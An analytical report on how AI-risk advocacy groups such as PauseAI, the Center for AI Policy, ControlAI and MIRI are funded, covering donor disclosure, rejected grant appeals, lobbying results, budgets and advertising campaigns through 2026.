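PauseAI's record gives some support to the idea that a blunt group can campaign effectively for a mild demand. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians, undeterred by the group's name, signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let the British government's AI Security Institute test a new model before releasing it. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model. The timing fits PauseAI UK's suggestion that the letter helped, but Google may have had other reasons.

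Other critics worry about accuracy. A commenter on *Where I Am Donating in 2024* had told PauseAI that some of its claims about cybersecurity were wrong and would make experts dismiss everything else it said. PauseAI corrected the claims, but the commenter still considered donations to PauseAI US harmful on balance, because that group seemed especially bad at avoiding actions that could backfire, and advised Dickens to give to PauseAI instead. Critics of the movement as a whole rarely distinguish between PauseAI and PauseAI US.

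### Anonymous donors in Britain

PauseAI UK has had to decide whether to take money from donors who don't want to be named. Its director, Joseph Miller, says much of the money now on offer comes with that condition. He would prefer to publish every donation, but he urgently needs to hire people.

Miller can see good reasons for donors to stay secret. A donor might work at an AI company and fear retaliation, or might support political candidates whom the companies' campaign funds could then attack. But a secret donor could also be an investor who wants PauseAI to go after one company and spare its competitors, or someone who has bet that AI shares will fall.

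He rejected keeping donors' identities secret even from the staff, because outsiders could never be sure that the staff didn't know, and the group would be unable to check for criminals or people under sanctions. Under his rules, anyone who gives more than £1,000 must provide a name, an email address and a country of residence. Those who give more than £10,000 must also say where the money came from, whether they are acting for somebody else and whether they have major financial interests in AI. The board decides whether to accept these larger gifts. The same rules cover advisers who steer other people's donations.

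These checks would probably catch a careless front for a company. They protect less well against the group's own need for money, since the four board members are Miller and three longtime PauseAI supporters, including Meindertsma. Miller also concedes that secrecy is awkward for a group that wants the public to see a pause as common sense, because its own donors won't publicly say they agree.

Anonymity also makes it harder to study who pays for these campaigns. PauseAI named the donors of at least 84 percent of its money in its 2025 list. If the national branches raise more of their own money from anonymous donors, future lists will account for a much smaller share of the funding.

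### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with an incendiary weapon. Police arrested a 20-year-old man. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and confirmed that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years before. The group said none of the 34 messages he had posted there explicitly called for violence. Elmore pointed out that the server had no connection to PauseAI US.

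Reporters soon looked into who funded the group. Goldman identified the Future of Life Institute as PauseAI's largest single funder. Goldman also quoted Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic, who argued that constant talk of extinction can radicalize anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force.

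The attack on Sam Altman's home was the kind of trouble Moskovitz had feared in 2024. Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, condemned it the same day in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), but the institute did not distance itself from the movement. About a month later, it published its grant to PauseAI US. Moskovitz also made a grant to PauseAI that year.

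PauseAI has tried to limit this risk by tightening control over its branches. They must accept a code of conduct, and the international group can revoke their right to use the name. Enforcing such rules is harder for a group that depends on volunteers.

### Stop AI

Very little is publicly known about who funds Stop AI, the breakaway group whose members have blocked entrances to OpenAI's offices. Dickens considered donating to it in 2024 but decided against it. He thought its founders kept changing their explanation of the purpose of the blockades, and he later found the evidence on disruptive protest mixed.

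Tax law also limits Stop AI's funding options. In 1975 the US tax authority ruled that a group whose main activity was organizing protests at which people broke the law could not qualify as a 501(c)(3) or a 501(c)(4). A cautious foundation would probably avoid Stop AI for this reason alone, whatever it thought of a permanent ban. Individuals are therefore the most likely donors, but this is a guess based on the rules, not on any list of gifts.

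### The appeal of November 2026

Complaints about funding have continued despite the grants of 2025 and 2026. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), published on November 25, 2026, called grassroots groups "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety, both as charities and as 501(c)(4)s. Vael Gates, the founder of HIC, compiled the appeal with an anonymous co-author. Most of the groups in it wrote their own descriptions, and nobody independently checked their claims.

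The estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* imply that donors gave roughly $570 million to AI safety in 2025. Everything PauseAI received from 2023 to 2025, plus a full year of PauseAI US's budget, comes to about $1.25 million, or 0.2 percent of that year's total. This small share doesn't prove that the groups deserve more, since someone who thinks small protests achieve nothing or alienate the AI companies could reasonably consider it too much.

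Gates thinks the chance to slow AI down may not last long and wants donors to act within weeks. Gates argues that groups that are always short of money learn to plan small, and that even after a donor agrees to give, it takes time to move the money and turn it into useful work. PauseAI's experience partly supports this. In mid-2026, about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, more than it could take in, while its leaders were trying to find enough money to last beyond October.

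## The Center for AI Policy: a lobbying group that lost its funders

The Center for AI Policy ran out of money in the spring of 2025, two years after it began, even though it did not organize protests or call for a pause. If donors had objected only to those two things, it should have found money more easily than PauseAI did.

Its executive director, Green-Lowe, had tactical reasons for asking Congress to require audits. Congressional staff gave the center's lobbyists blank stares and soon ended the meeting when they brought up a ban or a pause, but invited them back when they brought up audits. Green-Lowe thought a worldwide moratorium would probably protect people better, but he saw no way for his group to bring one about.

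Much of the center's model bill would still have made a pause easier to order. The bill would have required the largest data centers to verify who their customers were and wholesalers to report selling 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter. Green-Lowe argued that without such records, a government that wanted to halt AI development would lose months finding out who owned the chips. A donor who disliked a pause could therefore have had reasons to dislike this bill too, which makes the center a slightly imperfect test.

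### Easy money, then none

At its launch, the Center for AI Policy said its first money had come from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, and that it already needed more. Thomas Larsen was chief executive and Green-Lowe was legislative director. The center made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023, and much of the original volunteer team left soon afterwards. Larsen left in the spring of 2024.

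Hiring was harder than fundraising that year. Green-Lowe estimated that he spent about 80 hours finding and recruiting a new employee, and about one hour raising the money for a year of that person's salary. Several donors wrote six-figure checks after a single half-hour video call, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund awarded the center $288,000 the same year. Green-Lowe hired as fast as he could find suitable people, and the center reached its full staff of ten in January 2025.

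Funding then fell by more than half. By May the center had about $150,000 in reserve and needed at least $1.6 million a year, or $133,000 a month. Without new money it could pay its staff only until the end of that month, and any remainder would go to their unused leave, unexpected costs and an orderly shutdown. Green-Lowe saw little to cut, because events, office space and administration took up only about 7 percent of the budget and nearly all the rest went to salaries and health insurance. Two lobbyists already had to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

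He had five possible sources of money left, and most of them were slow. The Future of Life Institute would not announce its grants until June, and he did not expect the Survival and Flourishing Fund to pay before September. A private donor had promised money for a sister charity, but the IRS had not yet approved the charity. Even if all five had paid generously, the center would barely have covered its costs for 2025.

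### The eight who declined

Green-Lowe named eight donors and grantmakers he had approached without success. He wrote that none of them could give him a specific criticism of the center's work. They had told him, in various combinations, that other groups looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, and that third parties had advised against funding the center. He later published some of the replies.

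| Donor or grantmaker | Known response |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Respected the center's policy ideas but doubted its political skill and found its lobbying record too weak |
| Longview Philanthropy | Thought it was doing good work but had better policy groups than its donors could fund |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Declined after consulting advisers, without giving a reason |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Sent a standard rejection in March 2024 |
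| Manifund | No reason published |
| MIRI | No reason published |
| Scott Alexander | No reason published |
| JueYan Zhang | No reason published |

Manifund's place on the list is puzzling. Its staff said they had not previously spoken with the center and offered to put at least $50,000 of Manifund's limited budget for 501(c)(4)s toward the center's new appeal if the appeal raised that much on the platform. Green-Lowe may have meant individual grantmakers who use Manifund.

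Open Philanthropy gave the most informative reply, telling the center by email that 501(c)(4) advocacy groups had to clear an "especially high bar" because they were more sensitive to fund and their less favorable tax treatment made money for them scarce. It added that an ordinary charity could do the work the center did well, such as drafting policy and educating officials. This is fairly direct evidence that being a lobbying group counted against the center, though Open Philanthropy did not rule such groups out. Open Philanthropy did not mention a pause or complain that the bill was too strict, but a polite rejection might well leave out such objections.

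The strictness of the center's model bill can't easily explain the fall in funding, because donors were generous when its demands were tougher. In 2023 the center described its aim as a stop button for AI, and the first version of the bill, published in April 2024, relied more on government regulators than the version it published a year later for a Republican Congress.

One commenter guessed that Larsen's departure had mattered more. Larsen was well connected in AI safety, and donors may have been backing him personally. Green-Lowe agreed with another commenter who took up this theory, and complained that funders had given far too much weight to one man losing interest for mostly private reasons. But Green-Lowe had earlier said that Larsen left because he found political change harder than expected and doubted that the center could achieve enough before superintelligence arrived. A funder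 could reasonably worry about a founder leaving for those reasons.

The center also made mistakes that had little to do with lobbying. Several people told a former employee who later looked into the closure that the center's biggest mistake was hiring too quickly, which left some staff in unsuitable jobs and the team short of technical expertise. Staff also disagreed about the center's direction. After these conversations, the employee blamed the center's own failings more than before, but still thought funders set the bar for advocacy too high.

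Bad publicity may have contributed to the funders' refusals. A commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal who worked in government relations recalled an effective campaign, covered in Politico, to tie AI safety lobbyists to their donors, and thought it could have frightened some funders. Another commenter suspected, without much confidence, that the funders' links to AI companies had contributed, and gave Tallinn credit for supporting the center despite his stake in Anthropic. Neither had direct evidence about the eight refusals.

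### What 406 meetings can show

By Green-Lowe's own count, the center held 20 events and 406 meetings with congressional offices in just under two years, and mainstream news outlets quoted or featured it 46 times. He put the center's cost to its donors at about $2 million, or roughly $4,900 per meeting if the full amount is assigned to the meetings.

The count shows that the center worked hard and that congressional offices were willing to meet with it. It fits less well with Green-Lowe's claim that his staff met most of the people responsible for AI policy in both chambers about once a quarter. The 406 meetings average fewer than 60 a quarter. Even if the pace had doubled once the center had more staff, the claim would hold only if fairly few people handled AI policy for the whole of Congress.

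A meeting also does not mean that anyone changed their mind. Green-Lowe acknowledged that even unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting or two with a junior aide, because refusing would cause more trouble. He thought his group had gone well beyond that, since legislative directors and committee lawyers met its staff repeatedly and asked for advice.

His better evidence is what offices did afterwards. Three accepted the center's edits to draft bills, for example to strengthen a safety office or protect the financial independence of its officials. He would not name them, because that would break Washington's norms of confidentiality, so outsiders can't check how important the edits were. None of the three bills passed, though that Congress passed very little. Three offices also quoted the center's endorsements in their press releases. Anyone can verify this, but it is a small achievement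 for a group spending over $1 million a year.

The center was the only group listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act. The bill would have provided $5 million to develop ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers, so that a terrorist could not order the ingredients of a weapon designed with AI. Green-Lowe found it "pretty insane" that no other group had endorsed the bill. The center did something that better-funded organizations had neglected, though its endorsement might not have helped the bill much.

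Green-Lowe did not expect Congress to pass his model bill soon. He wanted congressional staff to know and trust the center by the time an AI disaster made them look for a plan. He thought the movement had wasted a similar opportunity in the spring of 2023, when legislators were alarmed and nobody had a bill to give them. This is a sensible reason to hold meetings that produce no laws for years, but it makes the work very hard to judge. Until a disaster happened, a group with excellent relationships could report the same number of meetings as one that staff merely tolerated.

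One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that if funders rewarded meetings, advocates would schedule hundreds of pointless ones. Green-Lowe answered that funders could also score the quality of the meetings. But congressional staff are best placed to judge that quality, and they have little reason to be frank with a lobbyist's donors.

### Closing down

In May 2025, Green-Lowe appealed to the public for donations and gave the center 30 days to raise money. Meanwhile, he encouraged his staff to look for other jobs. One supporter gave $10,000, which would fund the center for a little over two days.

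Another reader found the center's case persuasive but did not want to give alone. Political relationships take years to produce results, so a donation to a lobbying group is worth much less if the group closes a month later. The reader preferred a pact in which no one's money would be spent unless the total could keep the center open. Green-Lowe pointed to the Manifund appeal, which would return donations if it raised less than $50,000, an amount that would have funded the center for about 11 days.

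In the last post of the series that began with his appeal, Green-Lowe announced that he could no longer pay anyone and that the center had ceased operations for now. He maintained the corporation and its website and offered to return if funding became available. The former employee compiled internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor. Several people told the employee they would be excited to see a successor.

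### Green-Lowe's count of the grantmakers

Green-Lowe used the rest of the series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, to argue that the center's troubles were part of a general bias toward research over advocacy. He estimated that US AI policy had three researchers for every advocate and thought the ratio should be reversed. Researchers had already produced plenty of good proposals, he argued, but almost nobody was turning them into bills or pressing Congress to pass them. He called these proposals "orphaned" policies and described eleven of them.

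To explain why donors kept paying for research, he looked at who was choosing the grants. He went through the public biographies and LinkedIn profiles of staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He defined a political expert as someone who had worked full-time in politics or government for several years and had spent some of that time trying to persuade people. Policy research at a Washington think tank did not qualify.

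He counted each person with about two to four years of political experience, or with an unclear record, as half an expert, and each person with roughly one year as 15 percent of an expert. He also counted each person with an unclear record, and three of the people with minor political experience, as half a researcher.

| Background | People | Political experts | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear political expertise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
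| Close calls | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minor political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly academic-style research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | **31** | **5** | **19** |

Dividing 19 by 5 gives 3.8, or almost four researchers for each political expert.

The ratio of researchers to political experts depends heavily on the five close calls, which include jobs that Longview had advertised but not yet filled. It would be 2.2 if all five were counted as political experts and 8.6 if all five were counted as researchers. Researchers outnumber political experts either way, so that finding is more reliable than the ratio of four.

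Other choices are more open to question. Green-Lowe did the sorting himself, after most of these funders had turned him down. He grouped recent graduates with the researchers because he believed university had shaped their outlook. He left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous evaluators, as well as Moskovitz and Tallinn, who have the final say over much of the money. He gave everyone he counted equal weight, although a senior person at Open Philanthropy influences far more money than a part-time adviser to a small fund.

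The count also can't show that researchers favor research because of their background. If a funder hired at random from a field with three researchers for every advocate, it would end up with a staff much like the one Green-Lowe found. Those people might then fund research out of habit, as he believes, or because they had concluded it was more useful. He tried to rule out the second explanation by arguing, over several posts, that more research was the worse investment. A reader who disagrees with him about that has much less reason to see bias.

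Some of the replies Green-Lowe received fit his theory poorly. Open Philanthropy evaluated the center as a lobbying group and found its lobbying unimpressive. An evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted having no inside knowledge of Washington and relying mainly on what people there had said. At least one unfavorable verdict therefore seems to have come from people closer to politics than the grantmaker. Green-Lowe suspected that many such advisers were junior, perhaps in their first job in Congress, and that funders listened to them because they were friends. The published replies do not identify the advisers.

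His related complaint, that the funders' methods were too informal, is easier to accept. Green-Lowe had run competitions for homelessness grants in about 30 counties for five years. Applicants knew in advance how many points each result could earn, and they could see everyone's scores afterwards. The AI safety funders sent him no scores. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that no functional fund used formalized criteria, and that the manager's own fund deliberately employed people with different principles. Many foundations do publish scoring rules, though these work better for counting shelter beds than for estimating whether a conversation with a Senate aide will matter in 2028. Green-Lowe could still have learned from even a rough score sheet whether the center was losing points for its staff, its bill or its legal form.

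### Advocacy that could backfire

An Open Philanthropy employee had been wary of protest groups for fear that clumsy advocacy might backfire, and the same concern applies to lobbyists. In the discussion below *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, the fourth post of the series, Green-Lowe replied that this fear can't justify doing no advocacy at all, and that working with both parties largely removes the danger. The center had worked with both parties, and one of its lobbyists had previously worked for a Republican congressman and another for a Democratic congresswoman.

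Bipartisan lobbying can still lead to a bad law. Green-Lowe chose to lobby Congress partly because it very rarely repeals laws, which makes a good AI law more valuable but also means the country could be stuck with a bad one. The former employee suggested adding an expiry date or requiring Congress to renew the law. This would reduce the risk, but the law would lose some of the permanence Green-Lowe wanted.

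Some funders also worried that a mediocre group would take up attention that a better one needed. Green-Lowe had guessed that the average congressional aide had only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If so, one half-hour meeting with the center could take all of that time. The employee thought the opposite effect was more likely, because a good first meeting makes an aide more willing to take a second. Representative Bill Foster, who visited the center's exhibition of AI risks in February 2025, later attended other AI safety events.

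### Where the policy money went

The funders who refused the center were still spending money on AI policy. Longview reports that it directed more than $50 million in 2025 across AI, nuclear weapons and other catastrophic risks, and that its AI team supported "underfunded priority areas such as U.S. policy advocacy". This suggests that Longview was probably sincere when it told the center it had found better policy groups. But Longview does not publish reports on its private funds, which it uses partly for ambitious or confidential projects, so outsiders can't tell how much went to advocacy or whether any paid for lobbying. Its small public fund, which raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors that year, supported milder policy work such as training people for government jobs.

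A similar dispute arose in 2026 in the comments on *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research*, another appeal for donors to move their money. A commenter objected that Coefficient Giving had made more AI policy grants in 2025 than the author had found, and listed several worth over $1 million, including one to Global Shield for advocacy on global catastrophic risks. The author replied that all the recipients listed appeared to be 501(c)(3) charities, and that the search had been for large grants to 501(c)(4)s.

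The former employee roughly estimated that direct advocacy like the center's received about $20 million a year, or 2.5 percent of all AI safety money. Because funders do not disclose all their grants, the employee thought the true share could be anywhere from 1 to 15 percent. If the $20 million estimate is right, the center needed about 8 percent of that money. Open Philanthropy had funded Americans for Responsible Innovation, which concentrated on bills with a better chance of passing, such as those funding voluntary federal standards.

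Avoiding the word "pause" was therefore not enough to win over these funders. They would pay for a little lobbying by groups whose political judgment they trusted, but by 2025 they no longer trusted the center's. It is harder to say whether they would have trusted a more skillful group promoting the same bill. The employee knew of no other organization still lobbying for legislation as strong as the center's, so there was no close rival whose fundraising could be compared.

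## ControlAI and MIRI: paying for the call to ban superintelligence

ControlAI and MIRI both ask legislators for an international ban on superintelligence. The Center for AI Policy avoided that demand, yet both groups have outlasted the center. MIRI relied on savings and then on a few very large gifts, most of which it has made public. ControlAI has not disclosed its funders.

### ControlAI's undisclosed donors

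The most useful record of ControlAI's money comes from Germany, where groups that lobby the parliament have to register. The lobby register of the Bundestag (2026) lists between €110,001 and €120,000 in donations to ControlAI's American arm from February to December 2025. The only donor listed is Secure Future Research, the registered name of ControlAI's own British company, which gave the money without restrictions. The entry therefore shows only a payment from one part of the group to another.

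ControlAI doesn't have to name its outside donors, because neither a 501(c)(4) nor a British nonprofit company is required to publish them. Longterm Wiki found no disclosed major funders and reported that ControlAI was trying to raise £1 million around the end of 2025. ControlAI asks individuals for gifts of $100,000 or more and says it isn't set up to take smaller ones, so it probably depends on a few rich people or institutions. Tallinn could be one of them, since much of his giving doesn't appear on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists.

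ControlAI has close ties to Conjecture, a for-profit AI alignment research company in London. Wikipedia's *Draft:ControlAI* (2026), which editors had not yet approved, says that Andrea Miotti was Conjecture's head of strategy and governance before founding ControlAI. The EA Forum's page on Conjecture lists Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour as the company's founders. Leahy is now ControlAI's US director, and Alfour helped write its fundraising plan. Conjecture's investors have included the brothers Patrick and John Collison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried.

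None of this shows that Conjecture or its investors paid for ControlAI's campaigns. It is still a good reason to want a donor list, because a ban on superintelligence would probably hurt the largest AI companies much more than a small one like Conjecture. PauseAI has disclosed where most of its money came from, but ControlAI has named no outside donors.

### From deepfakes to briefings

ControlAI ran three campaigns between October 2023 and the middle of 2024, including the one against responsible scaling policies and one against deepfakes. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write that they are proud of the deepfake campaign, but that since the end of 2024 the group has worked only on the risk of extinction from artificial superintelligence (ASI). They now consider it a failure if staff spend time on job losses or autonomous weapons. They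 believe that people who only vaguely dislike AI will settle for half-measures.

In November 2024 the staff began contacting British parliamentarians, most of whom they did not know. They ended each briefing by asking the politician to support a public statement.

| Date | British supporters | Lawmakers briefed in all countries |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 0 | 0 |
| Late 2025 | More than 100 | – |
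| January 2026 | More than 110 | More than 200 |
| March 2026 | More than 110 | 279 |
| Spring 2026 | 120 | – |
| Latest count | More than 125 | More than 400 |

The late 2025 figure comes from the Wikipedia draft. The others come from ControlAI, mainly Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) and the group's home page, *Superintelligent AI*. About half of the British lawmakers who were briefed signed. That is a high rate, though politicians who agree to a briefing are probably more sympathetic than their colleagues. The supporters make up fewer than one in ten members of the two houses of Parliament.

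The campaign gained more than 100 supporters in Britain in about the first year but only roughly 25 since, partly because ControlAI moved on to other countries. In Canada, one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers now support the campaign. In the United States, one employee, joined by a second near the end, briefed 18 members of Congress in five months. This fits poorly with the Center for AI Policy's experience that talk of a ban makes meetings harder to get, although a first briefing is easier to get than a second.

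The British statement is much milder than ControlAI's own demand because it does not call for a ban. Signatories agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they call on the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A politician who wanted nothing stricter than the Center for AI Policy's audits could sign it, so the signatures don't show that all 125 signatories support a ban.

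ControlAI also tracks what lawmakers do after a briefing. By the spring of 2026 it had counted 21 public declarations in Britain, such as speeches or articles, that mentioned extinction from AI or preventing superintelligence. If each came from a different supporter, about one in six had gone further than signing. The House of Lords debated the subject on January 8 and 29, 2026. One supporter proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to recognize superintelligent AI as a threat and provide for emergency kill switches.

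Miotti describes ControlAI's budget only as small compared with the problem, so outsiders have to guess its size. The group had fewer than 15 people in 2025, and 15 people at an assumed £70,000 each would cost about £1 million a year. ControlAI also reports about 200 million ad impressions (single showings of an ad), including unpaid ones. If it had paid for all of them at $9 per thousand, the average YouTube price it quotes, they would have cost another $1.8 million, or about £1.4 million. On these guesses, each of the first 110 signatures cost between £10,000 and £22,000, if a full year's spending is assigned to them. The money also paid for the work in other countries and for a website through which 30,000 people, mostly American, have sent lawmakers more than 200,000 messages.

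### The $50 million plan

In the fundraising plan, Miotti and colleagues ask for about $50 million a year, slightly more than the Future of Life Institute spent in 2025, though they say the right figure could be from $30 million to $80 million. They put the chance of getting an international ban within a few years at about 10 percent with $50 million a year and about 30 percent with $500 million a year.

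| Work | What $50 million a year would pay for |
|---|---|
| Congress | About 18 advocates, enough to meet every member within three to six months |
| US states | About 6 people working on a few priority states |
| Other countries | More than triple the current effort in Britain, and a copy of the current British effort in every other G7 country and the EU |
| Advertising | $16 million of ad space and about 6 marketing staff |
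| Supporters | Growth from 180,000 email subscribers to 2 million within a year |
| Other work | Drafting laws and treaties, organizing local groups, and outreach to journalists and other public figures |

At prices from $23 down to $3 per thousand impressions, the $16 million advertising budget buys between 700 million and 5.3 billion impressions. The plan uses a round figure of 2 billion in the United States. At 800 million, toward the cautious end of the range, the average American adult would see an ad about three times.

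Three times is too few by the plan's own standard, which is that people need to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. The plan would therefore aim the ads at a smaller group, such as 10 percent of adults, who could each see them about 30 times. It also assumes that 60 percent of the ad money goes to the United States, but doesn't make clear whether the $16 million is the American share or the total. If it is the total, the American share buys only about 1.1 billion impressions at $9 per thousand. If it is the American share, all the advertising would cost about $27 million, more than half the budget.

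The next step is to email supporters. About 2 percent of subscribers currently respond when ControlAI asks them to contact their representatives. If it had 2 million American subscribers, 40,000 people would respond to each request, or about 92 in each congressional district. New subscribers may be less committed, and the plan assumes only that the response rate will not fall to a tenth of its current level. If it did, each district would produce about nine messages, which an office could easily ignore. The plan would concentrate on certain states to improve the odds.

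These estimates are rough but reasonable. The leap comes afterwards, when a campaign that many people have heard of has to produce a worldwide ban. The authors list six conditions:

1. ControlAI keeps a healthy internal culture while growing extremely fast.
2. Its cautious estimates, such as impressions per dollar, turn out to be right.
3. The method works at this scale, and donors keep paying if a ban takes more than a year.
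4. The issue becomes one of the ten most prominent in the United States and two or three other major countries.
5. Governments act on a correct understanding of the danger and do not get distracted.
6. The major powers, including the United States and China, join the ban, or the countries that do join are strong enough to deter the rest.

Each condition would need an average chance of about 68 percent, given that the earlier ones had come true, for the whole chain to have a 10 percent chance. If each had a 50 percent chance, the chain would have a 1.6 percent chance. If the first five each had an 80 percent chance, the sixth would still need about 31 percent for the chain to reach 10 percent. The plan offers some evidence for the early conditions, since ControlAI has hired inexperienced people who got results, but very little for the fourth or the sixth.

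The authors say that their percentages come mostly from gut feeling. In the LessWrong discussion of the plan, originally titled *USD50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, one of them explained that two authors had guessed separately and arrived at similar numbers. This author had first assigned a probability to each barrier, but did not trust the result, because people can make such an estimate as low as they like by adding barriers. Long chains of conditions do have this problem, but that doesn't make the gut feeling any more accurate. One reader saw no reason why the chance at $500 million should be 30 percent and not 3 or 0.3 percent. Donors can learn much more from the spending plan than from the 10 percent estimate. The authors changed the title after readers objected to putting the guess in the headline.

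Another assumption is that the campaign will meet little resistance. Miotti and colleagues note that the two sides of the American abortion debate spent roughly $400 million in 2024, and they expect to need less because almost nobody wants to die. But people can oppose a ban because they doubt that extinction is likely or believe that a rival country would cheat, and some opponents run very rich companies.

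The most serious objection in the discussion was that raising awareness could make things worse. Elon Musk heard that AI was dangerous and helped start OpenAI, and politicians who learn how powerful superintelligence might be could also decide to build it first. One author replied that entrepreneurs start companies regardless of what they hear, whereas democratic governments spread decisions among many people and should be more cautious. Another reader pointed out that politics has limited nuclear weapons, and was told that politics also created them. The author then argued that there is no point weighing every possible side effect of mass awareness, because a ban is impossible without it. But even if a ban requires mass awareness, that awareness could still make an arms race more likely than a ban.

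### MIRI's savings

Miotti and colleagues admire MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but think its success would be hard to repeat, since "you can't publish a book every week". The book grew out of MIRI's shift from technical research to public communication. MIRI announced a new strategy for this shift and began building new teams in 2024. By late 2025, it had about seven people in communications, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and a separate governance team that had drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

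MIRI could change direction without first finding donors who liked the new one. According to MIRI (2025), generous gifts in 2020 and 2021 let it go six years without a fundraiser while spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year. It had planned a fundraiser for 2024, the year Good Ventures, the field's largest donor, stopped funding it, but postponed it because it still had just over two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024). Few of the newer groups could have put off fundraising in the year they lost such a large donor.

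By the end of 2025, MIRI's reserves had fallen to about $10 million, enough to last 15 months at its expected 2026 spending of about $8 million. The 2026 budget included $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which by then was largely governance work.

### The book

MIRI spent much of 2025 preparing and promoting the book, which came out in September and reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon endorsed it, and interviews with the two authors drew millions of views. Some reviewers called it essential, while others dismissed it.

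MIRI says that producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned, but gives no figure. MIRI spent about $7.1 million in total in 2025, well within its usual range, so it probably paid for the book largely by reassigning existing staff.

MIRI did not write the book to make money. MIRI says that conversations with policymakers have become more productive, and that several members of Congress, whom it doesn't name, said the book had influenced their thinking. The members may only have been polite, and MIRI writes that it is too early to assess the book's impact with confidence.

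### The 2025 fundraiser

In December 2025 MIRI asked for $6 million, with a stretch target of $10 million. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* wanted a list of MIRI's recent projects and what each had cost. The commenter believed MIRI had kept most of its research private for fear that others would misuse it, and thought this might be acceptable to a few large donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public.

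The appeal raised $3.4 million, or 57 percent of the target, including the matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. More than two-thirds of the individual donations arrived on or after December 25. Two much larger gifts followed early in 2026 (MIRI, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026).

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| About 350 donors, December 2025 | $1.8 million | 11 percent |
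| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6 million | 10 percent |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9 million | 18 percent |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million | 61 percent |
| **Total** | **$16.3 million** | |

MIRI called this its largest fundraiser ever, even before the last two gifts. It had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, but now had about three times its previous reserves and could hire with more confidence.

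The book seems to have done little to increase small donations. The 195 new donors gave about $685,000, or 38 percent of the individual total. Even if all of them gave because of the book, their gifts covered less than a tenth of MIRI's spending that year. A weak cryptocurrency market may have reduced other gifts, since crypto-linked donors have given MIRI a lot in boom years.

Moskovitz's gift exceeded MIRI's annual budget and was about 20 times his 2026 award to PauseAI. It came less than two years after Good Ventures had stopped funding MIRI. His worry about being blamed for other people's politics evidently no longer kept him from funding a group that wants a worldwide ban. After years of independence from the field's largest funder, MIRI again owes much of its financial security to him. But because he has already paid, he can't withdraw his support from the next few years of work as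 easily as he could end an annual grant.

### An advertisement without an argument

In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic, based on the idea that people have signed up to the risks of superintelligence without accepting the terms. MIRI planned to show a video in cinemas and put up outdoor ads in New York. The campaign's cost is unknown. MIRI's 2026 budget set aside $1.2 million for all outreach costs other than staff, but it drew up that budget before the two large gifts.

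rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, welcomed the campaign but doubted that it would persuade anyone new to the subject. Neither the video nor the website defined superintelligence, which viewers might confuse with "Super Intelligence", Donald Trump's new name for AI in general. The video told them that superintelligence threatened everything they loved, but not why. rcc had no objection to an emotional appeal. The trouble was that this one made people feel bad about human extinction, which they already opposed, and then asked them to stop superintelligence without connecting the two.

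Caleb Biddulph replied that many people distrust AI companies and already know the idea of murderous machines from films such as *The Terminator*. He thought they might respond better to emotion first and arguments later. Seth Herd thought almost any advertising was better than none, because without ads, people conclude that nobody cares much.

Herd's point is a good defense of reminding people who are already worried, but it is less convincing for people who have never heard the argument, and a cinema audience will include many of them. ControlAI's strategists would also object, because they think vague fear of AI can lead to weak policies. MIRI could find out who is right fairly cheaply by asking people, before and after they watch the video, what they think superintelligence is and why it might be dangerous. MIRI said in its 2025 appeal that it needed to hire someone to measure which messages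 work.

### Signatures and sales

ControlAI's managers like to use signatures as a target because an inexperienced employee can understand the number and "make it go up". They also argue that staff can't fool themselves about a number. But staff can raise this one by making the statement easier to sign, which may be why the statement doesn't call for a ban. Signatures measure how well ControlAI gets politicians to say something in public, but not reliably how many would vote for its policy.

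A donor can learn even less about political influence from book sales. A bestseller list ranks a book's sales against other titles that week, and some buyers wanted to argue with the book. MIRI's interviews probably reached more people than the book did, though the authors were invited because of the book.

Speeches, amendments and hearings are better evidence, because they take up a politician's time and may carry political risk. By this measure, ControlAI seems to have achieved more for its money than MIRI, at least if its budget was anywhere near the guesses above. It can point to two debates and an amendment in Britain after little more than a year of briefings. MIRI spent several times the lower guess for ControlAI's budget and has less to show in any one parliament, though it reached a much larger audience and produced a detailed treaty that other campaigners can use.

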